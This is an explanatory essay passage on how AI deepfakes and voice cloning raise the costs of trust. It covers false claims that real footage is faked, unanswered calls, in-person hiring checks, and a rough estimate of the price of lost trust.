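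WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that partisans were more likely to call authentic footage fake when it made their own side look bad. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, which studies the integrity of digital records, gives recent examples of people dismissing real evidence, including footage of Alex Pretti's earlier confrontation with immigration officers.

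False claims of a deepfake can harm ordinary people too. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. The officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no sign that anyone had altered the video.

Neither team found that a politician's false claim lowered people's trust in the media generally. Grohmann and colleagues found that people who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less, but that could be because distrustful people are quicker to suspect a fake. A single lie about a video therefore seems to damage belief in that video more than trust in the media generally. A short experiment can't measure the effect of hundreds of such lies.

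### Calls that go unanswered

Experiments can measure how people judge a clip more easily than whether they ignore a call, but a clinic loses an appointment when a patient ignores its call. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten Americans said they generally didn't answer their mobile phone when an unknown number called. Most of them said they would listen to a voicemail, but 14% of all adults said they would ignore both the call and any voicemail.

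If those answers describe what people do, a clinic that rings 100 patients from an unfamiliar number will speak to about 19 of them straight away. Another 67 will hear its message, and 14 won't hear anything. The clinic has to handle up to 67 return calls, and some of the 14 may miss a test result. A patient who hears the message still has to decide whether the number it gives is genuine.

AI voice cloning can't have caused this, because the survey came about three years before cloning became cheap. Robocalls, which are automated calls that mostly sell things or try to cheat people, had already led Americans to leave calls unanswered. The share of people who completed an interview when Pew tried to reach them by telephone fell over two decades, from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012 and 6% in 2018. People may refuse a survey because they are busy or bored, so distrust explains only part of that fall.

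Voice cloning could still make matters worse by affecting the calls people do answer. Robocalls made people wary of unknown numbers, but a familiar voice used to be enough to convince them of who was calling.

### Remote job applicants

Employers have a similar problem with people they have met only on a screen. Some fake applicants are criminals. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, from Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme relied mainly on those identities and on laptops kept at her home, so it shows that impostors can get hired remotely but not how many use deepfakes.

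Some employers have gone back to interviewing candidates in person. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would hold at least one in-person interview for some jobs. He was concerned that candidates might use AI to answer the questions. That is a different problem from impersonation, but meeting in person deals with both.

The cost of an in-person interview to honest applicants depends on where they live. Suppose an employer interviews 40 people for a job, and the trip costs each of them $400 in fares and lost wages. If all 40 have to travel, the total cost is $16,000, and 39 of them don't get the job. If the employer interviews everyone by video first and invites only three finalists, the total falls to $1,200. An impostor might waste an hour of the interviewer's time, but he would still have to turn up in person to be hired.

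If the employer pays the fares, it also has a reason to ask for fewer trips. Even with fares paid, a candidate who cares for a relative may be unable to leave for a day, and one who lives abroad may need a visa. Requiring them to attend in person can exclude them from a job they could have done from home.

Judging applicants by ear would be a poor substitute. The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' test mistook about a third of real voices for AI, and an interviewer who did the same would reject many good candidates. Lavan and colleagues' British listeners were more likely to think a voice was human if it had a British accent than an American one. If interviewers react to unfamiliar accents in the same way, foreign applicants will have a harder time convincing them that they are human.

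### When checks reassure people

A visible check can also raise trust. A customer who knows that her bank confirms large transfers may feel safer keeping her savings there. If so, counting all the time she spends on the checks as a loss would overstate the harm.

Some evidence suggests that clear information restores belief. Schiff and colleagues found signs that a fact-check could cancel the liar's dividend. In the Obama experiment, people who saw how the trick worked were less likely to be unsure about what he had said. Lavan and colleagues also found that listeners believed human voices more when the artificial ones were easy to recognise. In each case people had a good way to separate real from fake, which a general warning doesn't provide.

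A check that works only some of the time could make people trust genuine content less. Ashraf reports that NIST has documented this problem with provenance labels, which record where a picture or recording came from. When a label was incomplete or falsified, people trusted even authentic content less than if it had no label. A bank that puts a "verified" badge on only some of its genuine messages could make customers suspicious of the rest.

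It is harder to show that reassurance keeps people using a service. Britain's instant payments grew 12% in the first year of the refund rule, which suggests that the extra checks didn't drive large numbers of people away. But customers had also gained a right to refunds, and instant payments might have grown anyway, so the growth doesn't show that the checks themselves made anyone feel safer.

A bank that surveys its current customers about its selfie check may find that most like it, because those who couldn't complete it have left. The fairest test would offer the check to some new applicants at random and compare what share of each group still used their accounts a year later.

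### Putting a price on lost trust

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calls the extra expense and effort of establishing what is true an "epistemic tax". As AI makes convincing evidence easy to fake, companies have to spend more on verification, newsrooms have to authenticate material to tighter deadlines, and people may start to doubt everything. The name fits because the burden falls on everyone, including people who have not been deceived, but that burden is much harder to measure than to describe.

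To calculate the cost of lost trust, an economist would need to know how many genuine contacts people receive, how many more of them they ignore because of AI, and what each ignored contact would have been worth. Suppose a bank makes a million genuine calls about suspected fraud, and each ignored call costs the customer $5 on average. If fear of voice cloning makes people ignore one more call in 100, the loss is $50,000. If it makes them ignore 19 more in 100, matching the fall in belief that Lavan and colleagues measured, the loss is $950,000.

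The experiments can't show which is closer, because participants' answers had no real consequences. A listener who clicks "AI-generated" after one sentence isn't hanging up on a real call from her bank, and someone who calls a video of Romney fake loses nothing by it. Survey answers about calls from unknown numbers are closer to real behaviour, but they don't separate fear of cloned voices from decades of irritation at sales calls.

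The closest figure to a total is Anderson and colleagues' very rough estimate of $30 billion a year in business lost to fear of fraud, but it dates from 2012 and covers shoppers and merchants worried about stolen cards. Adding a new figure for lost trust to the other costs of defensive friction would also risk double counting. For example, if a customer hangs up and spends ten minutes ringing her bank back, that time is already part of her verification burden.

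Any dollar figure for the trust lost to AI impersonation would be a guess at present. A bank could get a much better estimate for its own customers by notifying a random sample of them in its app before calling, then comparing how many answered with and without the notice. If 60% answered with the notice and 40% without it, the bank would know that at least 20 in every 100 customers had been ignoring calls they were willing to take. It still wouldn't know how many of them were worried about cloned voices.
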